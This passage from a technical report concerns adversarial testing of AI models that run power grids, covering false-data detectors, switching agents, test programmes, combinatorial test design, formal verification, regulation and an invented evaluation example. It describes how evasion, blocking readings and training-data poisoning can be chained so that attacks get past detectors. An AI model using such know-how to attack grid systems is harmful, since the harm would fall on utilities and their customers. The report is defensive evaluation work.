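| 39-bus | Fixed rule | 0.42 Hz | 788 | 6.7 s |
| 39-bus | Three learned detectors with identical results | 0.23 Hz | 509 | 14.7 s |
| 39-bus | Neural network that predicts the next reading | 0.62 Hz | 665 | 16.7 s |
| 118-bus | Fixed rule | 0.42 Hz | 2,352 | 9.7 s |
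| 118-bus | Two learned detectors with similar results | 0.16 Hz | 1,059 | 16.7–17.0 s |
| 118-bus | Neural network that predicts the next reading | 0.23 Hz | 1,141 | 14.8 s |

In Haider and colleagues' simulations, the learned detectors delayed relay trips by only 5 to 10 seconds, and every attack still reached the relay limit within the 20-second run. Their abstract nevertheless says that the detectors prevent trips. An operator could do little in an extra 5 to 10 seconds, although an automatic response might be able to use them.

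Which detector looks best on the 39-bus grid depends on the measure. The neural network allowed 31 percent more total deviation than the other learned detectors, but it delayed reaching the relay limit by two more seconds. All four had the same false-alarm rate. During the rise in demand, the neural network also accepted larger changes than the fixed rule did, so Haider and colleagues recommend checking learned limits against the fixed ones they replace.

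None of the detectors limited slow drift. With the learned detectors, the largest voltage deviations still reached 12 to 14 percent, above the study's limit of 10 percent. Chung and Zhang used a limit of 5 percent, so the two studies' violation counts cannot be compared directly.

The study used a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, but the published comparison between the model and the testbed covers only the grid's response to the rise in demand without an attack. The curves were similar, which supports the model of normal operation. The attack results come from a simplified model that omits communication delays and cascading failures, so the researchers measured how fast an attack can reach the relay limit, not how many customers would lose power afterwards.

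### Four US testing programmes

CESER (2026), the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, launched the Mjölnir testbed in April with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users upload a model and run adversarial tests on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose private data, and how it performs when something fails. Users can also run the same tests on several models to compare them.

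In July, CESER (2026) and Livermore announced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents that use them. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its model, so a test that only swaps models can miss problems. Stormbreaker lets users change one or more of these components, or the environment, and measure the effect. It can also make a task harder until the agent fails. Users can study an agent as a defender or a possible attacker.

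A test of combined attacks would need controlled changes like Stormbreaker's, though CESER does not describe such a test. An agent that reads both grid measurements and operators' notes might reject a false measurement alone but accept it if a false note seems to explain it. A tester could check for this with the usual four runs.

INL's programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), has access to a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. Huffman reports that many equipment makers at TAIGR's first workshop acknowledged having no systematic way to assess the risks of AI products. INL modelled TAIGR on a Department of Energy programme for testing industrial control equipment, and both are voluntary. In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet developed test procedures, so access to the test grid does not show that any AI models have been tested on it.

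Sandia National Laboratories leads STAISYS, a project to test machine learning in emulated energy systems. An emulation runs control software on virtual machines, so testers can attack the software without endangering a working grid. According to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, the project will develop realistic threat models and "AI kill chains", and measure the effects of different attacks and their uncertainty. A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, so STAISYS is the programme most clearly suited to testing chained attacks.

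| Programme | Who can use it | Are results public? | Does it apply attacks together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir | Utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories, researchers and other qualified organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stormbreaker | Utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and others, who can apply by email | Not stated | Not stated, but users can change several components |
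| TAIGR | Equipment owners and vendors who volunteer | INL promises a transparent method but does not mention results | Not stated |
| STAISYS | No outside access described | No results announced | Plans to model sequences of steps |

CESER funds STAISYS through a wider programme, *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, which aims to defend against attackers who use AI, use AI for defence, and protect the AI systems themselves. A project can serve only one of these aims, so funding for "AI security" does not necessarily pay for adversarial tests of grid models.

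The National Laboratory of the Rockies and Cornell Tech are doing similar work on AI models for local distribution networks and microgrids. They are developing a way to test these models by attacking the models in a controlled environment, and hardware-in-the-loop tests are planned to follow.

### Cost, repetition and secrecy

Critics can object that tests on real equipment cost too much, give different results each time and often stay secret. Cost is a serious limit. *SCEPTRE*, on Sandia National Laboratories' emulation system, notes that infrastructure in daily use is hard to test, so researchers rely heavily on models. In its flyer for the system, Sandia (2016) describes it as more cost-effective than real or laboratory-scale tests. That is a developer's claim about its own product, but simulated attacks can be quick to calculate. Each of Haider and colleagues' optimisations took less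 than nine minutes.

A laboratory could run most attacks in simulation and try only the harmful ones on hardware. But this plan would miss attacks that exploit something the simulation leaves out, such as a network delay, because they would seem harmless and never be tested on hardware. Testers should therefore reserve some hardware runs for attacks that had no effect in simulation.

Hardware tests are still useful when their results vary, because variable timing is part of what they should reveal, but they need more runs. Suppose a false reading trips a relay in seven of ten runs, and adding a second method raises that to nine. The increase is 20 percentage points, but its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 34 points, so the second method may have added nothing. With 200 runs of each attack, the margin would be about 8 points. *DRE*, another Sandia project, developed tools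 to study random variation and uncertainty in emulated tests, where that many runs are more practical.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. Khaw and colleagues' data are confidential, so other researchers cannot check the perfect detection score or the 100 percent evasion rate. But their attacker needed to know the detector's design and parameters, so a utility has good reason not to publish those details for a model it uses.

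But this secrecy is avoidable. Haider and colleagues released their code and data. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026), which tested attack plans from four language models against network monitors, contributed a dataset from a hardware-in-the-loop testbed. It covers just over 24 hours and contains 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated. A testing programme could publish its threat models, attack budgets, number of runs and measured harm without naming the utility or releasing the model. Without at least those details, a utility choosing between two products would have to rely on vendors' claims about how each one performed.

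## Which combinations to test when there are too many

No utility can test every combined attack. Suppose a tester considers six attack methods, each at three strengths and from four entry points: a substation, a data link, the control centre and the training archive. That gives 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 single tests. Combining them in order, without repeating any, gives 72 × 71 = 5,112 two-step attacks and 72 × 71 × 70 = 357,840 three-step attacks.

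| Steps in the attack | Number of tests | Time at ten minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 12 hours |
| 2 | 72 × 71 = 5,112 | 36 days |
| 3 | 72 × 71 × 70 = 357,840 | 6.8 years |

A hundred computers could finish the three-step attacks in 25 days, but a fourth step would raise the count to nearly 25 million. These counts treat each order as a separate attack, because poisoning a detector before trying to evade it is different from poisoning it afterwards. When two methods are applied simultaneously, order doesn't matter, so testing half the pairs is enough. The tester can also leave out impossible combinations, such as cutting a power line in the training archive, but still has to choose among the rest.

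### Following the routes an intruder could take

Testers who want to start from realistic access can choose their tests from attack paths. They draw the utility's computers, data links and models as points on a graph, and connect two points wherever an intruder could get from one to the other. A program then lists every path from a plausible starting point to a model, and the testers drop the paths that need more skill or access than the threat model allows.

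Suppose one path remains, from a supplier's remote login to the gateway that collects readings. At the gateway, the intruder can inject false data, alter readings to evade a detector, or block readings. Testing each of these three methods at three strengths gives 9 single tests, 54 ordered pairs of different methods and 162 ordered triples. The tester can run all 225 in under two days.

The attack graph shows what an intruder can reach, but not how much harm would follow. *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (2026) criticises attack graphs for this omission and adds that the standard catalogues of attacker behaviour largely leave out the physical system. A tester can estimate the harm by connecting the graph to a model of the grid, as in *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025). None of the attacks examined in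 its case study endangered the test grid, so a tester could give them low priority.

A connection missing from the graph is a worse problem, because every attack that uses it will be missing from the list. Before December 2025, a tester in Poland could easily have left out the mobile data network that the attackers used to get from a wind farm to a heat and power plant.

### Covering every pair of settings

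Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings. They use a covering design, a list of tests in which every pair of settings appears together at least once.

Take an attack that shifts one estimated phase angle and blocks some readings. The tester wants to vary the size of the shift, the number of blocked readings, the entry point and the load on the grid, with three options for each. All combinations would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but nine cover every pair:

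| Test | False shift | Readings blocked | Entry point | Grid load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5 | Substation | Low |
| 2 | 3% | 15 | Data link | Average |
| 3 | 3% | 60 | Control centre | High |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | Data link | High |
| 5 | 5% | 15 | Control centre | Low |
| 6 | 5% | 60 | Substation | Average |
| 7 | 10% | 5 | Control centre | Average |
| 8 | 10% | 15 | Substation | High |
| 9 | 10% | 60 | Data link | Low |

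In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. Suppose the detector fails only in test 8, and fails every time that test is run. No single setting can be the cause on its own, because each setting in test 8 also appears in two tests that the detector passed. The tester then runs test 8 four more times, each time changing a different one of its four settings. If the detector still fails with another entry point but passes after each of the other three changes, the failure depends on the shift, the blocking and the load together.

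For larger problems, finding the smallest possible design is itself very hard. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, practical tools settle for a nearly minimal one, and can exclude combinations that are physically impossible. In the example with six methods, there are 30 ordered pairs of different methods, and each pair has 144 versions because both methods have a strength and an entry point. A design of 16 tests covers every pair of settings within each pair of methods. The total is 480 tests instead of 4,320, or a little over three days' work. (The 5,112 in the first table also includes attacks that use the same method twice.)

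The evidence for this approach comes from ordinary software faults. The US standards institute, NIST (2016), reports that one or two parameters caused most of the failures studied, and that no known failure involved more than six. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, reports that in one web server a single value caused about 40 percent of failures, two values caused another 30 percent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 percent in total. NIST therefore considers testing all four-way to six-way combinations close to exhaustive.

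But an attacker may look for the rare combination that the tester skipped, whereas nobody chooses software faults to be hard to find. The nine tests above include only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations.

A covering design can also miss a failure that lies between the attack sizes it tests. In the triangle grid, the attacker adds 12 MW to meter A and must subtract a matching amount from meter C. If the tester tries subtracting only 5, 10 and 20 MW, all three attacks set off the residual alarm and the detector appears safe, even though subtracting 12 MW gets past it.

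Fixing the methods in each test and using the covering design for their settings is safer than treating the methods themselves as settings. The second approach might need fewer tests, because each of the six methods is then either absent or present in one of 12 forms, and 169 tests can cover every pair. But the average test would use between five and six methods, so one conspicuous method could set off the alarm every time and hide a dangerous pair among the others.

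### Searching for the worst attack

An optimiser can find values that a fixed list leaves out. It starts with one attack, changes it slightly, reruns the test, and keeps the change if the attack does better. In the triangle, subtracting 10 MW from meter C gives a residual of 2.9, subtracting 11 gives 2.3, and subtracting 12 gives 1.7, which is below the alarm threshold of 1.96. A reinforcement-learning attacker can also search over timing. The one on Grid2Op did this and defeated an agent that had withstood two simpler attackers.

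This kind of search can stop too early. In the triangle, falsifying meter A and blocking meter C succeed only together, so an optimiser that adds one method at a time and keeps only improvements would reject both. Starting the search from several two-method attacks in a covering design reduces this risk.

The tester should also score attacks on how much they harm the grid, not just on whether they evade detection. Otherwise, the optimiser may shrink the false value until it is harmless. An attempt that sets off the alarm should count as a failed attack.

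Testing combinations chosen at random is a useful baseline for judging a search method. If one in 1,000 three-step attacks succeeds, 1,000 random tests will find at least one successful attack 63 percent of the time. A search method that needs more tests to reach the same chance is not worth its complexity. Even a good search that finds no successful attacks does not prove that none exist.

### Proving that no attack in a set succeeds

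Formal verification can establish this, within limits. A verifier calculates bounds on the model's output that hold for every input in a set, instead of running the model on selected inputs.

Suppose a model has one input x, a demand figure between 0 and 2, and calls the grid safe if this score is positive:

score = 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The first maximum lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Combining the lowest first maximum with the highest second maximum gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the verifier cannot rule out a negative score. But those two values never occur for the same x, so the verifier splits the range at x = 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second maximum is zero, so the score is at least 0.5. For x from 1 to 2, the first maximum is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The model therefore classifies the grid as safe for every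 x from 0 to 2, including untested values.

Many neural networks consist largely of such units, each of which outputs either zero or its input. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, believed theirs was the first framework to verify networks for power-system use. Their networks classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. For a state x₀ that the network calls safe, a solver finds the

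minimum of (y_safe − y_unsafe) over all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where the two y values are the network's outputs for the two answers. If the minimum is positive, no change of up to ε in any number of inputs can alter the answer. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records whether its output is zero. With 150 units there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns, though the solver can rule out most of them in groups.

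On a 9-bus grid, the calculation took 5.5 seconds on average. After the researchers removed 80 percent of the network's connections, it took 0.3 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 98.3 to 97.8 percent. On a 162-bus grid, the solver had not produced a result for the full 400-unit network after 50 minutes, but it could handle the network once connections were removed.

The physical limits on grid data help here too. For the 162-bus grid, the researchers calculated how far generation could rise from zero while the neural network still classified every state as unsafe. They proved this for up to 59.4 percent of the range. When the solver excluded inputs in which generation did not match demand, the figure rose to 65.2 percent, close to the grid's true limit of 66.2 percent.

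If no proof is possible, the same solver produces an input that changes the network's answer, so testers can also use it to search for such inputs. They must then check each input with a conventional grid calculation, because a small change can make a safe grid unsafe, in which case the new answer is correct. Retraining the 9-bus network on 1,152 inputs for which its answer had wrongly changed raised its accuracy from 97.8 to 99.5 percent.

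### Larger grids and joint changes

Newer verifiers work more like the example with x. They bound the network's output with straight lines and split the input set into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. One of them, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

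Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used it on grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks take customer demand and predict the cheapest way to run the grid. Each demand in the input set could vary between 60 and 100 percent of its normal value. The table gives the largest amount by which a predicted voltage went outside its limits, on a scale where normal voltage is 1. "Proven limit" is the amount that the verifier guarantees no input in the set will exceed.

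| Grid | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven limit | Trained to reduce the worst case: worst of 5,000 tests | Trained to reduce the worst case: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118-bus | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the tested figure and the proven limit. A limit of 53 times normal voltage mostly reflects loose bounds rather than the network itself, and is useless to an operator. Including the bounds in training reduced the limit to 0.35 times normal voltage, but training took 42 percent longer. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.35 may be too high for wide use. The verifier had 100 seconds for each limit on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, and more time might have tightened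 some of the limits.

A proof can also cover two kinds of change at once. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verified networks that predict voltages from the power entering or leaving each bus and the properties of each line. On a 118-bus grid, they proved that 76.8 percent of predictions stayed within voltage limits when the power values could change by up to 1 percent. When the line properties could also change by up to 1 percent, they proved this for 76.6 percent of predictions, and the time per case rose from 17 to 21 seconds.

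Supporters of proof value it mainly because a single calculation covers every combination of changes within the two ranges, so the tester does not have to pick any. However, a quarter of the predictions either broke the limits or gave no clear answer. The ranges were also small, and the proofs assumed that every line was in service.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to one fixed model and one defined set of inputs, so it no longer holds if the utility retrains the model. Verifying a poisoned model can show that it breaks a rule for some input in the set. It can't show that someone tampered with the training data, or how the model behaves outside the set. The proof also doesn't protect against an intruder who replaces the model's file or changes its output directly.

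Blocked readings usually fall outside the set as well. If the set allows each reading to change by 1 percent, it excludes a reading that drops to zero. The tester can widen the set so that one meter may report any value within its physical range, which covers both false and missing readings from that meter. But the bounds become looser, and there can again be too many combinations to test. A grid with 304 readings has 46,056 pairs of meters, and checking every pair at 20 seconds per proof would take almost 11 days.

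Switching agents are even harder to verify, because each action changes the agent's next input, so a proof about one decision does not cover the thousands that follow. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that verifying such agents has to include this feedback and the passage of time. The grid studies above verified models that assess security, predict voltages or plan generation, not false-data or theft detectors.

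Verifiers can make mistakes too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on standard problems, and eight gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a running model rounds its numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold in practice.

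### Dividing the work and reporting the gaps

Proof works well for small changes to live readings when the model is fixed and the grid's wiring is known. Poisoning, blocked data, line outages and long sequences mostly have to be tested. For these, attack paths are the best guide to which methods and entry points to combine. A covering design can then spread a limited number of tests over their settings. Search is most useful for finding exact values, order and timing, starting from the attacks that did the most harm in earlier tests.

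Whatever the mixture, the tester should report the gaps as precisely as the results. An invented report on the six methods might contain these entries:

| Result | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proven | For 77 of 100 grid states, no change of up to 1 percent in any reading alters the answer. Model version 4, all lines in service. |
| Unresolved | For 23 states, the verifier reached its limit of 300 seconds. |
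| Failed | 12 of 480 tests with two methods |
| No failure found | 468 of 480 tests with two methods; 300 tests with three methods, chosen at random |
| Not tested | 3,840 of 4,320 ordered pairs of different methods; nearly all of the 207,360 ordered triples; any attack on the model's software |

The report should list unresolved cases in their own row. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that the verifier α,β-CROWN can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Counting "unknown" as a pass would treat a case as safe when the verifier had only run out of computing time. For a search, the report should also give the scoring rule, the starting points and the number of attempts.

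Only the random tests let the tester estimate what share of all triples would cause a failure. If none of 300 randomly chosen triples causes one, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the share is below 1 percent. There could still be about 2,000 successful attacks, and an intruder could search for them instead of choosing triples at random.

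## What a complete evaluation would cover

A record of the attacks a model withstood is of little use until someone decides which attacks the tests must include and how many failures are acceptable. Laws and official guidance leave both decisions mostly to the companies that build and run the models. The laws and guidance name several kinds of attack but contain almost nothing about testing them in combination.

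### The EU's AI Act and its standards

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect equipment or people, and excludes those used only for cybersecurity. A switching agent that relieves overloads might therefore be high-risk, while the false-data detector that checks its inputs might not be, even though an intruder could attack the agent through the detector.

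The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the main duties on robustness. High-risk systems must maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their cybersecurity must include measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no pass mark and does not mention combined attacks, but it requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks, so a regulator could argue that providers must address dangerous combinations they know about.

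Another clause of the article covers systems that keep learning after deployment. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A false-data detector that retrains on the readings it has accepted has this kind of feedback loop, which poisoning attacks exploit.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers faults and errors in one paragraph and attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and suggests how standards could make them more precise. Attacks and natural causes can both affect a model, its input or its training data, as the paper points out, so a tester needs results for both.

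The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that turn these duties into requirements a company can check. Once the Commission has formally listed such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Until then, companies have to rely on more general aids. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports exist, but a company could answer yes after testing only weak attacks.

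ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, gives more detail about methods but is not specific to power grids. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which verifiers use to produce proofs.

### Guidance from NIST and nine security agencies

The official guidance that comes closest to covering combined attacks is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which discusses models that take in several kinds of data, such as images and text. Redundant information does not necessarily protect such a model, even when an attacker alters only one kind of data. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several kinds at once, so defences built only against single-kind attacks are unlikely to be robust. A detector that reads both voltages and network traffic faces a similar problem, although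 the evidence does not come from grids.

This guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept. The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still current, with a correction to one page pending.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is closer to the concerns of control room operators. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, which recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that may include real hardware, and only then in live operation.

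The agencies also recommend regular red-team exercises, threat models that include poisoning and adversarial inputs, and thresholds at which the operator switches back to non-AI tools. They give no values for those thresholds, and their chapter on testing does not mention combined attacks. They warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

### North American grid standards

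In North America, transmission companies must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), which took effect on 26 May, approves a standard meant to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on many low-impact facilities, whose combined effect could be much greater than the loss of any one of them. Such an attack hits several sites at once, but an intruder could use the same method at every site. The standard covers security management, so a utility could comply without ever testing its own models against attacks.

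FERC has approved 11 more revised standards, which allow utilities to run several virtual computers on one machine (Federal Register, 2026). This may make some testing easier, since CISA notes that virtual controllers speed up tests that do not need to model physical effects.

NERC also released a roadmap for future standards in January 2026. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports that one of the NERC roadmap's key findings is the grid's growing dependence on low-impact systems. According to the American Public Power Association, the roadmap describes these systems' exclusion from the standards for medium- and high-impact systems as a security risk.

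In an industry survey reported in *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026), attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, and supply-chain attacks ranked first. Of the 88 responses, 43 showed fatigue with the number of risks, so the order near the bottom deserves little weight. The presentation recommends measures such as stronger login checks and encryption, but none of its recommendations concerns testing AI models. NERC's method for scoring risks already considers whether an attacker could coordinate several actions, so a later version of the roadmap could cover combined attacks without a new method.

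Another proposal could affect utilities that run their models on a supplier's computers. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a "100-series" of standards that would exist alongside the current ones and suit cloud services better. As of April, NERC was still exploring the proposal.

### Ten steps, in order

An operator who wants a complete evaluation has to assemble it from these texts and from research. The order of the steps matters because each uses the results of earlier ones.

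| Step | Evidence it produces | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System boundary | A map of the model, its data sources, its retraining and everything that uses its output | Two safeguards that depend on the same data link |
| 2. Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, with reasons | A route to the model that no planned test uses |
| 3. Clean baseline | Errors, false alarms and harm without faults or attacks | A model that is too inaccurate to use |
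| 4. Natural faults | The same measures with failed sensors, lost links and unusual weather | A failure that needs no attacker |
| 5. Strong single attacks | Damage from each method at several budgets | The weakness to repair first |
| 6. Selected combinations | Damage from simultaneous and chained attacks, and a list of those not tested | A weakness that one method creates or hides for another |
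| 7. Closed-loop consequences | Overloads, voltage violations and lost supply | A small model error that causes serious harm |
| 8. Recovery and fallback | The time to restore normal operation, and a record of whether the backup worked | A backup that relies on the same false data |
| 9. Independent review | Results from testers who did not build the model, including their own attacks | A test that was too weak or a wrong assumption |
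| 10. Retesting after changes | The earlier tests repeated on the new version | An old weakness that a repair or retraining has reopened |

For the first step, CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and any other components that rely on them. The inventory should include the archive that supplies the training data as well as the live data link. Otherwise, the tester may not think of the archive as part of the detector and may leave out poisoning attacks.

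The clean baseline should include the number of false alarms as well as their rate. A detector that checks the grid once a minute and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal snapshots would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If an intruder falsifies 60 snapshots in that year and the detector catches 54, only about 9 percent of its alarms are genuine. Operators may start to ignore the alarms, and then even a high detection rate does little good.

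A complete evaluation would test the model under natural faults before testing it under attack, to show how much of the damage in the attack tests could occur without an intruder. If the model fails whenever a link goes down, the operator should fix that weakness first and then repeat the tests.

The single-attack tests should measure how quickly the model produces an output as well as whether the output is correct. Sánchez Collado describes sponge attacks, which delay a model's output by using up its computing resources.

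The fallback should also have simpler triggers than an alarm that recognises attacks, such as missing data, a recommendation that breaks a line limit, or disagreement with a conventional calculation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which the model has already failed to do. The test should include the staff who take over, because CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to work without it.

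An independent reviewer is especially useful when a vendor has tested its own product. CISA allows an operator to accept proof of a vendor's security audit instead of conducting one. This saves the operator work but lets the vendor choose the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look powerful but soon fail against attacks their developers did not foresee, partly because trying to break one's own defence is difficult and slow. The reviewer should therefore run new attacks as well as check the vendor's report.

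A complete evaluation must include retesting after changes that seem unrelated to security. For example, a vendor may quantise a model, storing its numbers with less precision so that it fits on a small substation device. Vassilev and colleagues warn that quantisation can add new weaknesses to those the model already has. New meters, a new power line or an updated gateway can also invalidate earlier test results.

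### A detector that feeds a switching agent

Every number in the following example is invented. A transmission operator wants to use a learned false-data detector and a switching agent together. The detector examines each set of readings. If it finds nothing wrong, the agent uses the readings to recommend a switching action, which a human operator approves or rejects. The detector retrains each month on the readings it has accepted.

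The threat model assumes an intruder who controls the gateway that collects 12 readings from one substation. The intruder knows how both models work and can alter or block up to six readings at a time, but can reach the training archive only through altered readings that the detector accepts.

The testers use three methods:

- Evasion alters six readings so that the detector accepts them and the agent recommends the most harmful action the attacker can find.
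- Blocking stops six readings.
- Poisoning makes small changes to six readings throughout the month before the detector retrains.

When evasion and blocking occur together, the intruder alters three readings and blocks three, so the limit is still six readings. Poisoning requires an extra month of access, so the testers do not present tests that include it as equal-budget comparisons.

Each test uses the same 1,000 simulated scenarios. A scenario counts as harmful if a line stays above its emergency limit for ten minutes or any customer loses supply. The simulation assumes that the operator accepts every recommendation. Before testing, the company and its regulator agree that the share of harmful scenarios must be below 3 percent in every test, at 95 percent confidence. They choose this figure because manual switching leads to harm in about 3 percent of scenarios when an intruder falsifies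 the operators' screens.

The table gives the number of harmful scenarios in two rounds of tests, with the upper confidence limit in brackets. The second round followed the repairs described below.

| Test | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No fault or attack | 4 (0.9%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Natural faults | 9 (1.6%) | 6 (1.2%) |
| Evasion | 15 (2.3%) | 16 (2.4%) |
| Blocking | 12 (1.9%) | 7 (1.3%) |
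| Poisoning, no later attack | 6 (1.2%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Evasion and blocking | 31 (4.2%) | 17 (2.5%) |
| Poisoning, then evasion | 58 (7.2%) | 24 (3.4%) |
| Poisoning, then blocking | 16 (2.4%) | 8 (1.4%) |
| Poisoning, then evasion and blocking | 96 (11.3%) | 22 (3.1%) |

In the first round, the models pass every test that uses a single attack method, so a company that ran only those tests would have approved them. But the models fail against three of the four combinations of methods, and the worst combination causes harm more than six times as often as evasion alone.

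Poisoning accounts for much of the damage, but the poisoned detector causes almost no harm until the intruder uses the wider range of readings it now accepts. A tester who checked the retrained detector only on normal data would find nothing unusual.

### Repairs and the deployment decision

The company makes two repairs. The agent now gives no recommendation if two or more readings from one substation are missing, and in that case staff switch by hand. The company now trains the detector on a substation's readings only if they are consistent with readings from meters elsewhere.

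The testers then connect a real gateway to the simulation, and the first repair fails in 8 of 40 runs. When a reading is blocked, the gateway keeps sending the last value it received instead of marking the reading as missing. The simulation had always marked blocked readings as missing, so it could not have revealed this fault. The company adds a check on the time stamp of each reading, and the testers repeat all the tests with attacks recalculated for the repaired system.

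The second-round results are much better, but two still miss the pass mark. Combining poisoning, evasion and blocking now does slightly less harm than poisoning and evasion alone, because missing readings can make the agent stop. A real intruder would leave out the blocking, so the 3.4 percent result for the attack without it is the one to act on.

The repairs also make the agent stop when readings are missing, which happens about 1.5 percent of the time in normal operation, or 131 hours a year. An intruder can stop it by blocking two readings. Control room staff must then return to manual switching, which is acceptable only if they still practise it.

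The company has at least three choices:

| Choice | Test results that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent switch lines without approval | All of them, with no operator to catch an error | Reject |
| Use it for advice, with monthly retraining | All of them; the worst upper limit is 3.4% | Postpone |
| Use it for advice, with a fixed detector | Those without poisoning; the worst upper limit is 2.5% | Approve for six months |

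The approval covers one version of each model and the current wiring. It ends after six months because a detector that isn't retrained becomes less accurate as demand and equipment change. The company must also confirm that each approved version was trained on clean data, since turning off retraining doesn't undo earlier poisoning.

The company will approve monthly retraining later only if poisoning followed by evasion causes harm in no more than 20 of 1,000 scenarios. It also plans a trial that gives operators some bad recommendations, because the simulation cannot show how many they would reject.

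### Who sets the pass mark

No official text gives a figure like the 3 percent in the example. Vassilev and colleagues do not set one because acceptable risk depends on the application. CISA expects infrastructure operators to set their own thresholds for returning to conventional tools.

A single error limit for every model would be too strict for some and too loose for others. A model that gives staff advice they can overrule needs a less strict limit than one that acts by itself, and a grid with plenty of spare capacity can tolerate more errors than one without.

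But a utility should not set the limit alone, because its customers and neighbouring grids would suffer much of the harm from a blackout. A vendor has even more reason to prefer a lenient limit. It would be better for a regulator or reliability body to decide how much harm to the grid is acceptable, and for the utility to work out what that means for each model. An independent reviewer could then check the calculation. All of them should agree on the limit before they see any results, or they may be tempted to choose one that the model has already met.

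The limit should also depend on how many attempts an intruder gets. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of causing harm and the attempts are independent, the chance of harm at least once in 20 attempts is 46 percent. Keeping that chance below 10 percent would require a limit of about 0.5 percent per attempt. In the second round of the example, the system reached that rate of harm even without an attack. The company therefore cannot rely on the model alone and also has to detect and remove the intruder before 20 attempts.

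A useless model can also reach the pass mark for attacks. A detector that flags every reading misses no attacks, so the operator also needs limits on false alarms and on errors when there is no attack. Even then, there may be no clear best choice if one detector catches 90 percent of attacks with 500 false alarms a year and another catches 85 percent with 50. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting such trade-offs together, since in most cases no choice is mathematically best. The people who will answer the alarms should help choose.

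### Reporting uncertainty

In the example, poisoning followed by evasion caused harm in 2.4 percent of scenarios. This is below the 3 percent maximum, but the system failed because the upper confidence limit was 3.4 percent. The same system would have passed with 3,000 scenarios and the same rate of harm, because the larger sample would have lowered the upper confidence limit to 2.9 percent.

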